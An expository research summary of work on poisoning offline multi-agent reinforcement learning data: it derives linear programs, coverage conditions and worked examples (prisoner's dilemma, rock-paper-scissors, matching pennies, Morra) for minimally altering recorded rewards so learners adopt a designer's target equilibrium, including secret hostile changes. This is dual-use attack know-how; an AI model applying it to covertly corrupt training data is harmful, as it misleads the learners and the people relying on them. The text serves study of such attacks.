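In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the dataset has one record of each joint action and the designer wants silence to dominate with a margin of 0.5. Betrayal is ahead by 1, so the designer must shift the comparison by 1.5. It has to do this for each of the two prisoners and against each of the partner's two actions. No reward appears in more than one of these four gaps, so the lowest possible cost is 4 × 1.5 = 6. One solution is:

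| | Silent | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −2, −2 | −3.5, −2.5 |
| **Betray** | −2.5, −3.5 | −4, −4 |

Ma and colleagues' redesign of the same game costs 10, because it puts silence further ahead than necessary against a partner who betrays.

Other solutions also cost 6. For example, the designer could raise the reward for mutual silence to −0.5 instead of lowering the reward for betraying a silent partner. The choice affects the cost when some joint actions have more records than others. Moving an average reward by $x$ costs $x$ times the number of records in the average, whether the designer changes a few records a lot or all of them slightly. With 10 records of mutual silence and 100 of a prisoner betraying a silent partner, closing that prisoner's gap costs 15 if the designer raises the reward for mutual silence and 150 if the designer lowers the reward for betrayal. In games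 with more than two actions, raising the reward for the target action can also close several gaps at once.

More realistic learners put a confidence interval of half-width $\rho(a)$ around each average. The designer now needs the low end of the target action's interval to exceed the high end of every alternative's interval by $\iota$:

$$\tilde R_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})-\rho(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ \ge\ \tilde R_i(a_i,a_{-i})+\rho(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota.$$

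This makes the target action dominant even if the data overstate its reward and understate the alternative's by as much as the intervals allow.

With a half-width of 0.25 in the dilemma, each gap grows from 1.5 to 2, because the designer must allow 0.25 for silence and 0.25 for betrayal. The total rises from 6 to 8, provided that the limits on rewards allow it. The designer could now set both rewards to −3 wherever exactly one prisoner betrays. Silence would then be worth at least −2.25 against a silent partner, and betrayal at most −2.75.

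A half-width of 0.25 from a single record would be optimistic. With the illustrative formula $2/\sqrt N$, it takes 64 records of each joint action, and the cost is then 8 × 64 = 512. More generally, with $N$ records of each joint action the cost is

$$4N\left(1.5+\frac{4}{\sqrt N}\right)=6N+16\sqrt N.$$

More data therefore increases the total change to the rewards but reduces the change per record. With 100 records of each joint action, the designer changes the rewards by a total of 760, of which 160 is due to uncertainty. With 10,000 records of each, the total is 61,600, of which less than 3% is due to uncertainty.

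### Carrying the bounds back from the last period

In a Markov game, the players compare Q values, so the designer needs a lower and an upper bound on every Q value. Wu and colleagues calculate these bounds backward. In the last period there is no future, so the bounds are just the ends of the reward intervals. In an earlier period $h$, with $\pi^*$ as the target policy, the lower bound is

$$\underline Q_{i,h}(s,a)=\tilde R_{i,h}(s,a)-\rho_h(s,a)+\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\underline Q_{i,h+1}\big(s',\pi^*_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

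where $P$ ranges over all the transition probabilities that are plausible for that state and joint action. The upper bound $\overline Q$ adds $\rho$ instead of subtracting it, takes the maximum over $P$, and uses the upper bounds from the next period. Both formulas assume that everyone follows the target policy from the next period on, as the definition of a Markov perfect equilibrium allows. The designer then requires, at every state and period,

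$$\underline Q_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi^*_{i,h}(s),a_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ \overline Q_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

for every player $i$, every alternative $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions.

Uncertainty about later rounds raises the cost of earlier ones. Suppose the prisoners always play the dilemma twice, with one record of each joint action in each round and every half-width equal to 0.25. The second round costs 8, as before. In the first round, the designer must also account for the value of the second. Mutual silence in the second round is worth −2 according to the changed records, but any value from −2.25 to −1.75 is plausible. The first-round constraints use −2.25 after silence and −1.75 after betrayal, which adds 0.5 to each first-round gap. The first round therefore costs 4 × 2.5 = 10, and the whole game costs 18.

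This is more caution than the designer's goal requires. In any single plausible game, the second round is worth the same whether or not a prisoner betrayed in the first, so it cancels out when the prisoner compares first-round actions. Gaps of 2 would therefore be enough in both rounds, for a total of 16. Wu and colleagues prove that if the constraints hold, the target is the unique dominant-strategy equilibrium of every plausible game. They do not prove the converse, so the smallest change that satisfies their constraints may not be the smallest that installs the target. Some of the extra caution is justified when different actions lead to different states, because the estimates for those states can then be wrong in opposite directions.

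### Why the problem is still a linear program

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software can solve very large ones. The objective here is a sum of absolute values, but the designer can replace each one with a new unknown $t$ that must be at least $\tilde r-r$ and at least $r-\tilde r$. Minimizing the sum of the $t$'s then gives the same answer. The averages are weighted sums of the new rewards because the designer doesn't change how often each joint action appears. For the same reason, the half-widths are fixed numbers. If learners based their intervals on how much the recorded rewards vary, changing the rewards would also change the half-widths, and the constraints would generally no longer be linear.

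The transition probabilities are harder to handle. The most favorable $P$ for an alternative action depends on the later Q values, which depend on rewards the designer has yet to choose, so the constraint, written directly, multiplies two unknowns together.

Wu and colleagues avoid this with linear programming duality, which pairs every maximization problem of this kind with a minimization problem that has the same optimal value. Let $\hat P(s')$ be the estimated probability of reaching state $s'$, and suppose each probability may be off by up to $\rho^P$. The best plausible future for the alternative action is then equal to

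$$\min_{u,v\ge 0,\ w}\ w+\sum_{s'}\Big[\hat P(s')\,(u_{s'}-v_{s'})+\rho^P\,(u_{s'}+v_{s'})\Big]$$

subject to $w+u_{s'}-v_{s'}\ge \overline Q_{i,h+1}(s',\pi^*_{h+1}(s'))$ for every $s'$. The later Q values now appear alone on one side of a constraint, and the new unknowns $u$, $v$ and $w$ are multiplied only by numbers taken from the data.

For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states, worth 5 and 3, each with an estimated probability of 0.5 that may be off by up to 0.1. The highest plausible expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. In the paired problem, the solution is $w=4$, with $u=1$ for the better state and $v=1$ for the worse, which gives 4 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2. Any other values that satisfy the constraints give at least 4.2. The designer can therefore add $u$, $v$ and $w$ to its own unknowns without underestimating the alternative.

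Solving all the periods in one program can cost less than fixing each period separately. Suppose a dataset has 400 two-period episodes, with 100 for each joint action in the first period. Mutual silence leads to state X, and any other outcome leads to state Y. The prisoners face the same dilemma again in both states, with 25 records of each joint action in X and 75 in Y. If the designer ignores uncertainty and wants a margin of 0.5, closing every gap separately costs 150 in X, 450 in Y and 600 in the first period, for a total of 1,200.

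The designer can close the gaps in X by raising the reward for mutual silence there from −2 to −0.5, rather than lowering the reward for betraying a silent partner. This costs the same, but it also makes reaching X worth 1.5 more to each prisoner. The first-period gaps against a silent partner then need no further changes, which reduces the total cost by 300, to 900.

### How much data the designer needs

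The method requires full coverage, meaning that the dataset must include every combination of period, state and joint action. Suppose it has no record of the row prisoner betraying a silent partner, and everyone knows only that rewards lie between −5 and 5. The learner then cannot rule out a reward of 5 for this betrayal. The reward for silence would have to be at least 5.5 to stay ahead by a margin of 0.5, which exceeds the maximum of 5. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one combination is missing, the designer's problem has no solution for some learners. A pessimistic learner that assumed the worst about the missing outcome might still stay silent, but the designer cannot count on that.

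This requirement is hard to meet because dominance must hold for every combination of the other players' actions, including ones that sensible players would avoid. Records of experienced prisoners who always betray would contain only one of the four joint actions. A strict Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game requires much less coverage.

Each combination must also appear often enough. Wu and colleagues show that a solution exists if

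$$\iota\ \le\ 2b-(H+1)\,\rho_h(s,a)\quad\text{for every } h,\ s \text{ and } a.$$

The proof uses the same extreme design as in the one-shot case, with $b$ for every target action and $-b$ for anything else. Suppose all the half-widths equal $\rho$. In the first period, following the target policy is worth at least $H(b-\rho)$, because each of the $H$ rewards could be lower than recorded by $\rho$. An alternative action is worth at most $-b+\rho$ in the first period and $b$ in each later period, when the player is back on target. The later rewards add no further uncertainty here, because they are already at the maximum and the learners know that no reward exceeds $b$. The difference between the two bounds is

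$$H(b-\rho)-\big[-b+\rho+(H-1)b\big]=2b-(H+1)\rho.$$

Uncertainty about the transitions does not appear in the condition, because this design makes the target policy equally rewarding in every state.

In a one-shot game with equal half-widths, the condition is also necessary, since two averages cannot be more than $2b$ apart. In longer games it is only sufficient, so the designer may succeed with less data. The condition also does not determine the cost. The extreme design may change nearly every reward in the dataset, and the linear program then searches for a lower-cost design.

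To turn the condition into a number of records, Wu and colleagues use a standard formula for the half-width, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\rho_h(s,a)=2b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(H\,|S|\,A^n/\delta)}{N_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $A^n$ the number of joint actions, and $\delta$ a small probability of error that the learners accept. The condition then holds if every combination appears at least this many times:

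$$N_h(s,a)\ \ge\ \frac{4b^2(H+1)^2\,\ln(H\,|S|\,A^n/\delta)}{(2b-\iota)^2}.$$

For a game with two players, two actions each, ten states and five periods, with $b=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\iota=0.1$, the logarithm is $\ln 4000\approx 8.29$, and the formula gives about 331 visits to each combination of state and joint action in each period. There are 40 such combinations per period, so the dataset needs at least 13,240 episodes, even if the visits are spread evenly. A one-shot game with the same actions, limits and margin needs only about 20 records of each joint action. Doubling the number of periods from five to ten raises the requirement from 331 to about 1,205 visits per combination.

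These figures assume that learners know rewards cannot exceed $b$. Wu and colleagues omit this limit from the confidence bounds in the linear program they write out for Markov games, to simplify the notation. In that version, uncertainty about later rewards also raises the upper bound for the alternative action, and the extreme design works only if $\iota\le 2b-2H\rho$. The five-period example would then need about 919 visits to each combination instead of 331.

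The number of visits needed per combination rises slowly with more players, because the number of joint actions appears inside a logarithm. Under the original condition, ten players with two actions each would need about 552 visits per combination in the same five-period game. But each period would then have 10,240 combinations of state and joint action, so the dataset would need more than 5.6 million episodes.

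## Changing recorded data from zero-sum games to install a pure Nash equilibrium

Making a policy dominant requires data on every joint action, including ones that sensible players rarely try. In a two-player zero-sum game, the designer needs less data because a strict Nash equilibrium is the only equilibrium. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibria for Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) bases a method for changing datasets on this fact. It is the conference version of *On Faking a Nash Equilibrium* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023).

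The designer has the same access to the dataset as before, but each record now needs only one reward value, which is the amount player 1 gains and player 2 loses.

### The games in which the target is the only equilibrium

Let player 1 choose the row of the payoff table and player 2 the column. Player 1 wants a large entry and player 2 a small one. If player 1 deviates alone from the target $(a_1^*,a_2^*)$, play moves to another entry in the target's column, so player 1 loses by deviating if the target is the largest entry in that column. If player 2 deviates alone, play moves along the target's row, so player 2 loses if the target is the smallest entry in that row:

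$$R(a_1,a_2^*)\ <\ R(a_1^*,a_2^*)\ <\ R(a_1^*,a_2)\quad\text{for every } a_1\neq a_1^* \text{ and } a_2\neq a_2^*.$$

(The inequalities printed in the paper's definitions run the other way, but its examples and the linear program in its appendix agree with this version.)

Wu and colleagues call the set of games that satisfy these inequalities the unique Nash set of the target. A payoff table can be treated as a point with its entries as coordinates, so a three-by-three table is a point in nine dimensions. Each inequality compares two coordinates, so the games that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The games that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities, so the designer requires a margin $\iota$ in each one, which moves the faces slightly inward.

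In a Markov game, the same inequalities apply to the Q values at every state and period. Unlike in general-sum games, all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so the Q value of an early action does not depend on which equilibrium the learners expect later.

### The games the learners might infer

The designer also needs a model of how the learners will interpret the data. Wu and colleagues define the set of all games that the learners might estimate from a dataset and then solve. They call it the theory-of-mind set, though "inferred set" is a plainer name.

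The inferred set contains one game if the learner treats averages as the true values, and more if the learner is more cautious. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proposes an algorithm that keeps a separate pessimistic estimate for each player. Since player 2 loses what player 1 wins, pessimism lowers the entries in player 1's estimate and raises them in player 2's, so the inferred set contains two games. In a Markov game with uncertain transitions, the set can be a polytope with exponentially many corners.

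The designer encloses the inferred set in a box and works with the box instead of the set's exact shape. Within the box, each entry can vary independently by up to its half-width $\rho(a)$ on either side of the average. For a Markov game, the sides of the box are the lower and upper bounds on the Q values, which the designer computes backward from the last period, as in the dominance method.

The box usually contains games that the learners would never infer, so the designer has to change the data more than necessary. Suppose the learners consider only the two games above, with the same penalty $\beta$ on every entry. Adding or subtracting $\beta$ throughout a table changes no comparison within it. So if the target is the strict equilibrium of the averages, it is also the strict equilibrium of both games. But the box also contains a game in which the target entry is $\beta$ lower and one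 of its rivals is $\beta$ higher, so the designer has to widen each gap by an unnecessary $2\beta$.

### Moving the box inside the polytope

A change to the data succeeds exactly when the whole inferred set lies inside the unique Nash set. The designer solves a slightly stricter problem, in which the whole box has to satisfy the inequalities with margin $\iota$. For a one-shot game, this means minimizing the one-time cost subject to

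$$\tilde R(a^*)-\rho(a^*)\ \ge\ \tilde R(a_1,a_2^*)+\rho(a_1,a_2^*)+\iota,$$

$$\tilde R(a^*)+\rho(a^*)\ \le\ \tilde R(a_1^*,a_2)-\rho(a_1^*,a_2)-\iota$$

for every alternative $a_1$ and $a_2$.

The box around a three-by-three game has 512 corners, but these constraints amount to checking that two of them lie inside the polytope, which ensures that the whole box does. In both corners, the other entries in the target's column are as high, and the other entries in its row as low, as the data allow. The target entry is at its lowest in one corner and at its highest in the other.

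As with dominance, this is a linear program, and duality handles uncertain transitions. If the inferred set is a box, the cost approaches the lowest possible value as $\iota$ shrinks to zero.

The designer has less freedom in a zero-sum game than in a general-sum game, where raising the reward for the target action can remove several incentives to deviate at once. In a zero-sum game, raising the target entry gives player 1 more reason to stay with the target action but gives player 2 more reason to deviate. If the designer raised the entry to $b$, player 2 could not lose by deviating.

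Overwriting the recorded actions with the target actions, instead of changing rewards, would erase the evidence about deviations. Wu and colleagues point out that learners that penalize missing data might then not adopt the target. Their condition for success also covers changes to actions, but the linear program doesn't, because changing actions also changes the counts that the averages and half-widths depend on.

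### Why the target's row and column are enough

The constraints involve only the entries in the target's row and column, which are $2A-1$ of the $A^2$ entries, or 5 of 9 with three actions each and 19 of 100 with ten. The learners may believe anything about the rest, because each player can secure the target's value by playing its target action. Even if they believe an unrecorded outcome outside that row and column gives player 1 a very large reward, player 2 would have to help bring it about and has no reason to.

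A gap in the row or column is another matter. Cui and Du use this example:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Action 2** | no data | 0.75 |

If the missing entry is 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose action 1. If it is 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose action 2. More data on the other three entries would not help. Whatever the learners play, their possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games.

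A designer who wants both players to choose action 1 faces the same obstacle, because cautious learners cannot rule out a high value for the missing entry. Learners that fill missing entries with zeros would be easier to steer, as long as the designer knew they did this.

Cui and Du prove that data on every deviation from an equilibrium by one player are necessary and sufficient to learn it from a dataset. The designer needs the same cross-shaped pattern of data, but around the target equilibrium rather than the original one. A dataset can therefore be sufficient to install a false equilibrium but not to learn the true one. In rock-paper-scissors, learning the true equilibrium requires data on all nine entries because it mixes all three actions, while installing "both play rock" requires only the five entries in its cross.

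In a Markov game, the designer needs this cross at every state and period, including states that the target policy never reaches.

### Rock-paper-scissors from five records

Wu and colleagues work through exactly this case. A win pays player 1 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The dataset has one record for each of the five entries in the cross, and the target is for both players to play rock:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
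|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | no data | no data |
| **Scissors** | −1 | no data | no data |

The target entry, 0, has to be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. Scissors already satisfies both conditions, because rock beats it. Paper violates both. With $\iota=0.01$ and learners that take the averages at face value, the linear program gives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
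|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Paper** | −0.01 | no data | no data |
| **Scissors** | −1 | no data | no data |

Each of the two changed entries moves by 1.01, for a total of 2.02, which is the smallest total possible. The entry for rock against paper starts 2 below the entry for paper against rock and must end at least 0.02 above it, so the two entries must move by at least 2.02 in total, whatever the value of the target entry.

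For comparison, Wu and colleagues use a simple change that works for any game, setting the target entry to 0, the rest of its row to $b$ and the rest of its column to $-b$. With $b=1$, this changes both paper entries by 2, for a total change of 4. The dominance method cannot be used here because four joint actions have no data.

A reward of 0.01 would look odd in a game where every round is a win, a loss or a tie. If the designer could use only −1, 0 and 1, as in Han and colleagues' version of the problem, the target entry would have to be 0, with −1 below it and 1 beside it. The simple change would then be the smallest possible, with a total of 4. This restriction matters much less when the dataset has many records of each entry. With 100 records of rock losing to paper, the designer can turn 50 losses into wins and one into a tie. The average reward is then 0.01 and the total change is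 101, or 1.01 per record, but every record is still a win, a loss or a tie.

### How precise the data must be

Wu and colleagues prove that the designer can succeed if the cross has data at every state and period and every half-width satisfies

$$\rho_h(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{b-\iota}{4H}.$$

The proof uses the simple change. Suppose all the half-widths equal $\rho$. Following the target policy is worth 0 according to the changed data, but the rewards could be off by $\rho$ in each of the $H$ periods, so its value could be as low as $-H\rho$. If player 1 deviates in the first period and then returns to the target, its total is at most $-b+H\rho$. The target is therefore safe if

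$$-H\rho\ \ge\ -b+H\rho+\iota,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho\ \le\ \frac{b-\iota}{2H}.$$

The same calculation applies to player 2, so the published condition requires intervals to be at most half as wide as this design can tolerate. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the condition allows a half-width of up to 0.2475, while the design works up to 0.495. At 0.25, just above the published limit, the linear program still has a solution. It sets the two paper entries to 0.51 and −0.51, and its cost is 3.02 times the number of records per entry.

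Installing a pure Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game requires data on fewer entries than installing dominance in a general-sum game, but it can require more data on each. In the earlier five-period example, with two actions each, ten states, $b=1$ and $\iota=0.1$, the same formula for the half-width implies that $\rho\le(b-\iota)/(2H)$ requires about 4,100 visits to each combination in the cross, and the published condition requires about 16,400. Installing dominance in a general-sum game would take about 919 visits per combination if the bounds likewise ignore the limit on rewards. The zero-sum target needs more because its entry must leave room for a gap both above and below, so each gap can be at most $b$ rather than $2b$.

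### Matching pennies with random rewards

In their other experiment, Wu and colleagues generate datasets for a noisy version of matching pennies. They draw each recorded reward uniformly from these ranges:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| **Tails** | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

The target is for both players to choose heads. The same game describes a penalty kick in soccer, where a designer might want to change the number of goals. Wu and colleagues compare the average costs of three ways to install the target:

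| | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear program for a Nash equilibrium** | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
| **Simple change** | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |
| **Dominance method** | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |

The average rewards explain the size of most of these changes, if the sample sizes count records of each joint action. Player 1's reward averages 0.5 when both players choose heads and −0.5 when only player 2 switches to tails. Player 2 would therefore switch, and preventing this requires a shift of just over 1 per record. The simple change moves three averages by 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, or 2.5 per record in total. This matches the result for 100 samples. For ten samples it predicts about 25, and the stated distributions do not explain why the reported figure is much lower, at 16.08.

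The dominance method appears to need twice as much change to the rewards as the linear program, but this is probably because its total counts both players' rewards. Raising the average for heads against tails from −0.5 to 0.51 also makes heads dominant for both players. Player 1 then gets 0.51 for heads against tails and only 0.5 for tails, and player 2 loses less by choosing heads whatever player 1 does. So with typical data, dominance should need about the same change as a Nash equilibrium here. The dominance method was built for general-sum games, where each player's reward is a separate number. Changing each player's reward by 1 in 100 samples gives a total of about 200, close to the published 198.38. Counting both players' rewards would also double the total for the Nash equilibrium.

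Suppose a rock-paper-scissors dataset has one record of each of the nine joint actions. To make rock dominant, the designer must also make it better than scissors against an opponent who plays paper. Scissors initially earns 2 more than rock there, so this takes a change of 2.01, and doing the same for the other player takes another 2.01. Dominance therefore requires a total change of 4.02, compared with 2.02 for the Nash equilibrium, counting each reward once in both cases.

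Both experiments measure only the cost of changing the data. Wu and colleagues do not train learners on the changed datasets to see what they play.

### Why noisy data rule out a mixed target

In ordinary matching pennies, where the winner gets exactly 1 from the loser, both players choose heads half the time. Player 1's probability of heads has to leave player 2 indifferent, which gives

$$p=\frac{R(T,T)-R(T,H)}{R(H,H)-R(H,T)+R(T,T)-R(T,H)}=\frac{2}{4}.$$

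If the reward for mutual heads were 1.1 instead of 1, $p$ would be 2/4.1, or about 0.488. With a half-width of 0.1 on every entry, the equilibrium $p$ ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 across the plausible games, so the designer cannot make one mixed policy the equilibrium of all of them.

Wu and colleagues give a general reason why a box of games can support a pure target but not a mixed one. A pure target can be a strict equilibrium, so the games that support it fill a region that can contain a small enough box. A mixed target requires exact indifference, and the games that satisfy this equation form a surface, which cannot contain a box that has some width in every direction.

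The result rules out exact control but still allows approximate control. In this example, a half-width of 0.01 would keep $p$ between 0.495 and 0.505, which may be close enough for some purposes. If the learners treat the averages as exact, or know the payoff table exactly, the box shrinks to a point and the result no longer rules out exact control. Wu and colleagues install mixed targets in games whose payoffs are known exactly.

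### Other games and other kinds of data

The method does not carry over directly to general-sum games, where a strict equilibrium can exist alongside other equilibria. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies general-sum Markov games, but its designer sets the rewards directly instead of changing a dataset. To deal with the other equilibria, the designer publicly recommends the target, which the players can then check. A designer who wants to keep changes to the records secret can't make such a recommendation.

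McMahan and colleagues also show that randomized behavior can be strict if a mediator coordinates it. The coin toss in the half-repaired dilemma is an example, because obeying it earns more than any fixed action. Such a target would remain an equilibrium under small errors in the rewards. But a mediator cannot make randomized behavior strict in two-player zero-sum games. Each player can secure at least its equilibrium value by ignoring the mediator, and those two values sum to zero, as do the players' rewards from obeying. So at least one of them loses nothing by ignoring a randomized recommendation.

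The guarantee could also weaken if learners use data differently. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) replaces pessimism with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A learner that keeps this penalty while solving the game gives some probability to every action the reference policy uses, so it would not play a pure target exactly, even if the target were the strict equilibrium of every plausible game.

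Datasets may record people's preferences between outcomes instead of numerical rewards. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies how learners can withstand corruption of such data. A designer would have to change the recorded comparisons, and the learners' estimated rewards would generally not be weighted sums of those comparisons, so the linear program would need a different form.

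## Rewriting a known zero-sum game to install a mixed equilibrium

A small error in the payoffs can move a mixed equilibrium, so a designer who works through noisy data cannot install one exactly. Wu and colleagues' paper on exactly known games studies a setting without this noise. The designer rewrites the payoff table of a two-player zero-sum game and gives the players the new table. The players then compute a Nash equilibrium by any method they like, so the target must again be the only Nash equilibrium.

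The designer chooses a mixed strategy $p$ for player 1 and $q$ for player 2, and can also set a range for the game's value $v$, the average amount player 1 wins from player 2 at equilibrium. The designer wants to change the reward table as little as possible while keeping every new reward in $[-b,b]$.

### Reasons to want a mixed equilibrium or a different value

One reason is fairness. In a simplified version of the game two-finger Morra, each player shows one or two fingers. Player 1 wins the total number of fingers if it is even and pays that number if it is odd:

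| | One | Two |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 2 | −3 |
| **Two** | −3 | 4 |

At equilibrium, both players show one finger with probability 7/12, and player 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. A benign designer might want to make the game's value zero without changing how people play, but the same control over the value could let a hostile designer favor one side.

Some equilibria are also hard for people to work out, and the designer might replace them with a simpler one, such as choosing every action equally often. If the actions stand for roads or advertising slots, a mixed equilibrium can keep all of them in use. In a board game or video game, it can make play more varied and therefore more entertaining.

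A hostile designer has another reason to install a mixed equilibrium. Wu and colleagues argue that most games have mixed equilibria, so players may become suspicious of a game with a pure one. The argument is more convincing for large payoff tables than for small ones. If the entries are independent draws from a continuous distribution, a two-by-two zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium two-thirds of the time, but a ten-by-ten game has one only about once in 9,200 cases.

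### When a mixed equilibrium is the only one

Mathematicians were studying games with a prescribed mixed equilibrium by the 1970s, but Wu notes that their conditions do not convert easily into constraints for minimizing cost. Wu and colleagues prove that $(p,q)$ is the only equilibrium exactly when the table passes two tests. One concerns what each action earns:

$$\sum_j R(i,j)\,q_j\ \begin{cases}=v & \text{if } p_i>0\\ <v & \text{if } p_i=0\end{cases}\qquad\quad \sum_i p_i\,R(i,j)\ \begin{cases}=v & \text{if } q_j>0\\ >v & \text{if } q_j=0\end{cases}$$

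All the actions a player uses must give it the same average reward, and any other action must give it strictly less. Player 2's reward is the negative of the matrix entry, so larger entries are worse for it. In Morra, showing one finger gives player 1 an average reward of $(2\times 7-3\times 5)/12=-1/12$, and showing two gives $(-3\times 7+4\times 5)/12=-1/12$.

With weak inequalities, this would be the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The inequalities must be strict for the equilibrium to be unique. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) proves that if an unused action does as well as the used ones, there is always another equilibrium. For example, if player 1 in Morra had a third action with the same payoffs as showing two fingers, it could switch between the two without changing the payoffs.

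The other test is whether the indifference equations have a single solution. For player 2's mix, they are

$$\begin{pmatrix} R_{IJ} & -\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^{\top} & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} q_J\\ v\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf 0\\ 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $R_{IJ}$ is the part of the table with only the actions the players use, $q_J$ holds player 2's probabilities for its used actions, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The upper rows require every action player 1 uses to earn $v$, and the last row requires player 2's probabilities to add up to 1. The payoff table with this extra row and column is the bordered matrix, and it must be invertible.

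For a two-by-two game with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the determinant of the bordered matrix is $a+d-b-c$. It is 12 in Morra and 4 in matching pennies. If the determinant is zero and both players are indifferent between their two actions, all four entries are equal, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

Larger games can fail this test less obviously. Here is a four-action relative of rock-paper-scissors:

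| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **4** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Playing each action a quarter of the time is an equilibrium, and it leaves both players indifferent among all four actions. But a player who plays actions 1 and 3 half the time each also breaks even on average against any opponent, because actions 2 and 4 each beat one of them and lose to the other. The game therefore has many equilibria, and its bordered matrix is not invertible.

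To see why the two tests together are enough, suppose that player 2 had another equilibrium mix, $q'$. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so $q'$ would also be in equilibrium with $p$. Then $q'$ could use only player 2's target actions, since the others do strictly worse against $p$. Because $p$ uses all of player 1's target actions, each of them would have to earn $v$ against $q'$. So $q'$ would solve the same equations as $q$, and since the matrix is invertible, those equations have only one solution, which means $q' = q$. The same argument works for player 1.

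### Why both players must mix over equally many actions

An invertible matrix has to be square, so the two players must use the same number of actions. If player 1 uses $k_1$ actions and player 2 uses $k_2$, the equations for player 2's mix have $k_2+1$ unknowns (the probabilities and the value) and $k_1+1$ conditions. When $k_2$ is larger, the solutions include at least a line through $q$. A short step along this line keeps all of player 2's probabilities positive and leaves player 1's unused actions strictly worse, so it gives another equilibrium. When $k_1$ is larger, the same argument applies to player 1's mix.

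Wu gives the smallest example, in which player 1 has one action and player 2 has two. For player 2 to choose each action with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, the two rewards must be equal. But then choosing either action every time is also an equilibrium.

*On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) gives a related dimension count for games with more players. Almost all zero-sum games made up of matrix games between pairs of players have a unique equilibrium if the players' strategy spaces have an even total dimension and no player's space accounts for more than half of it. With two players, this means that their strategy spaces have equal dimensions.

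Equal numbers of actions are also sufficient, apart from a limit on the value. Wu and colleagues show this by constructing a game for any such target, which they call extended rock-paper-scissors. Number each player's used actions from 0 to $k-1$ and arrange them in a circle. When player 1 uses action $i$, its reward is

$$-\frac{c}{p_i\,q_{i+1}}\ \text{ against action } i+1,\qquad \frac{c}{p_i\,q_{i+2}}\ \text{ against action } i+2,$$

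and zero against any other used action. The constant $c$ keeps the rewards between −1 and 1. Against $q$, the loss and the win contribute $-c/p_i$ and $c/p_i$, so every action earns zero on average, and the same cancellation works for player 2. An unused action costs whichever player tries it 1 against any used action. If both players choose among three actions equally often, this is ordinary rock-paper-scissors. With one action each, it is the simple change already described for pure targets.

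The designer can scale down this game's entries and then add any number $v$ to each, which makes the game's value $v$ without changing the equilibrium. The value can therefore be any number strictly between $-b$ and $b$. It cannot be exactly $b$, because every used entry would then have to equal $b$. A mixed equilibrium would not be unique in that case, and a pure target would require player 2's unused actions to give it a loss greater than $b$. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that a designer can install a mixed target exactly when both players use the same number of actions and the range of acceptable values includes one strictly between $-b$ and $b$.

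### Solving an easier problem and adding a small random game

The indifference conditions are linear in the rewards because $p$ and $q$ are fixed, but requiring invertibility directly would make the optimization problem nonconvex and hard to solve. Wu and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Relax And Perturb.

The algorithm first ignores invertibility and finds the table that changes the original rewards least. This table must satisfy the indifference equations, make every unused action worse by at least a margin $\iota$, have a value in the chosen range and keep all rewards within $[-b+\lambda,\,b-\lambda]$, where $\lambda$ is a small number. The problem is a convex program if the measure of change is convex, and a linear program if that measure is the total size of the changes.

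The algorithm then draws a random number $\varepsilon$ between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ and adds $\varepsilon$ times the extended rock-paper-scissors game for the same target. Every used action earns zero on average in that game, so the players stay indifferent and the value does not change. The rewards stay within the limits because no entry changes by more than $\lambda$.

Adding the random game makes the table invertible with probability 1. The determinant of the new bordered matrix is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$ of degree $k-1$. It is not zero everywhere, because the extended rock-paper-scissors game dominates for very large $\varepsilon$, and that game's bordered matrix has a nonzero determinant. So the determinant is zero for at most $k-1$ values of $\varepsilon$, and a random draw from an interval has probability 0 of hitting one of them.

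In the four-action game above, uniform play is already an equilibrium, so the relaxed program changes nothing. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second step gives:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −1.01 | 0.01 |
| **3** | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | −1.01 |
| **4** | −1.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

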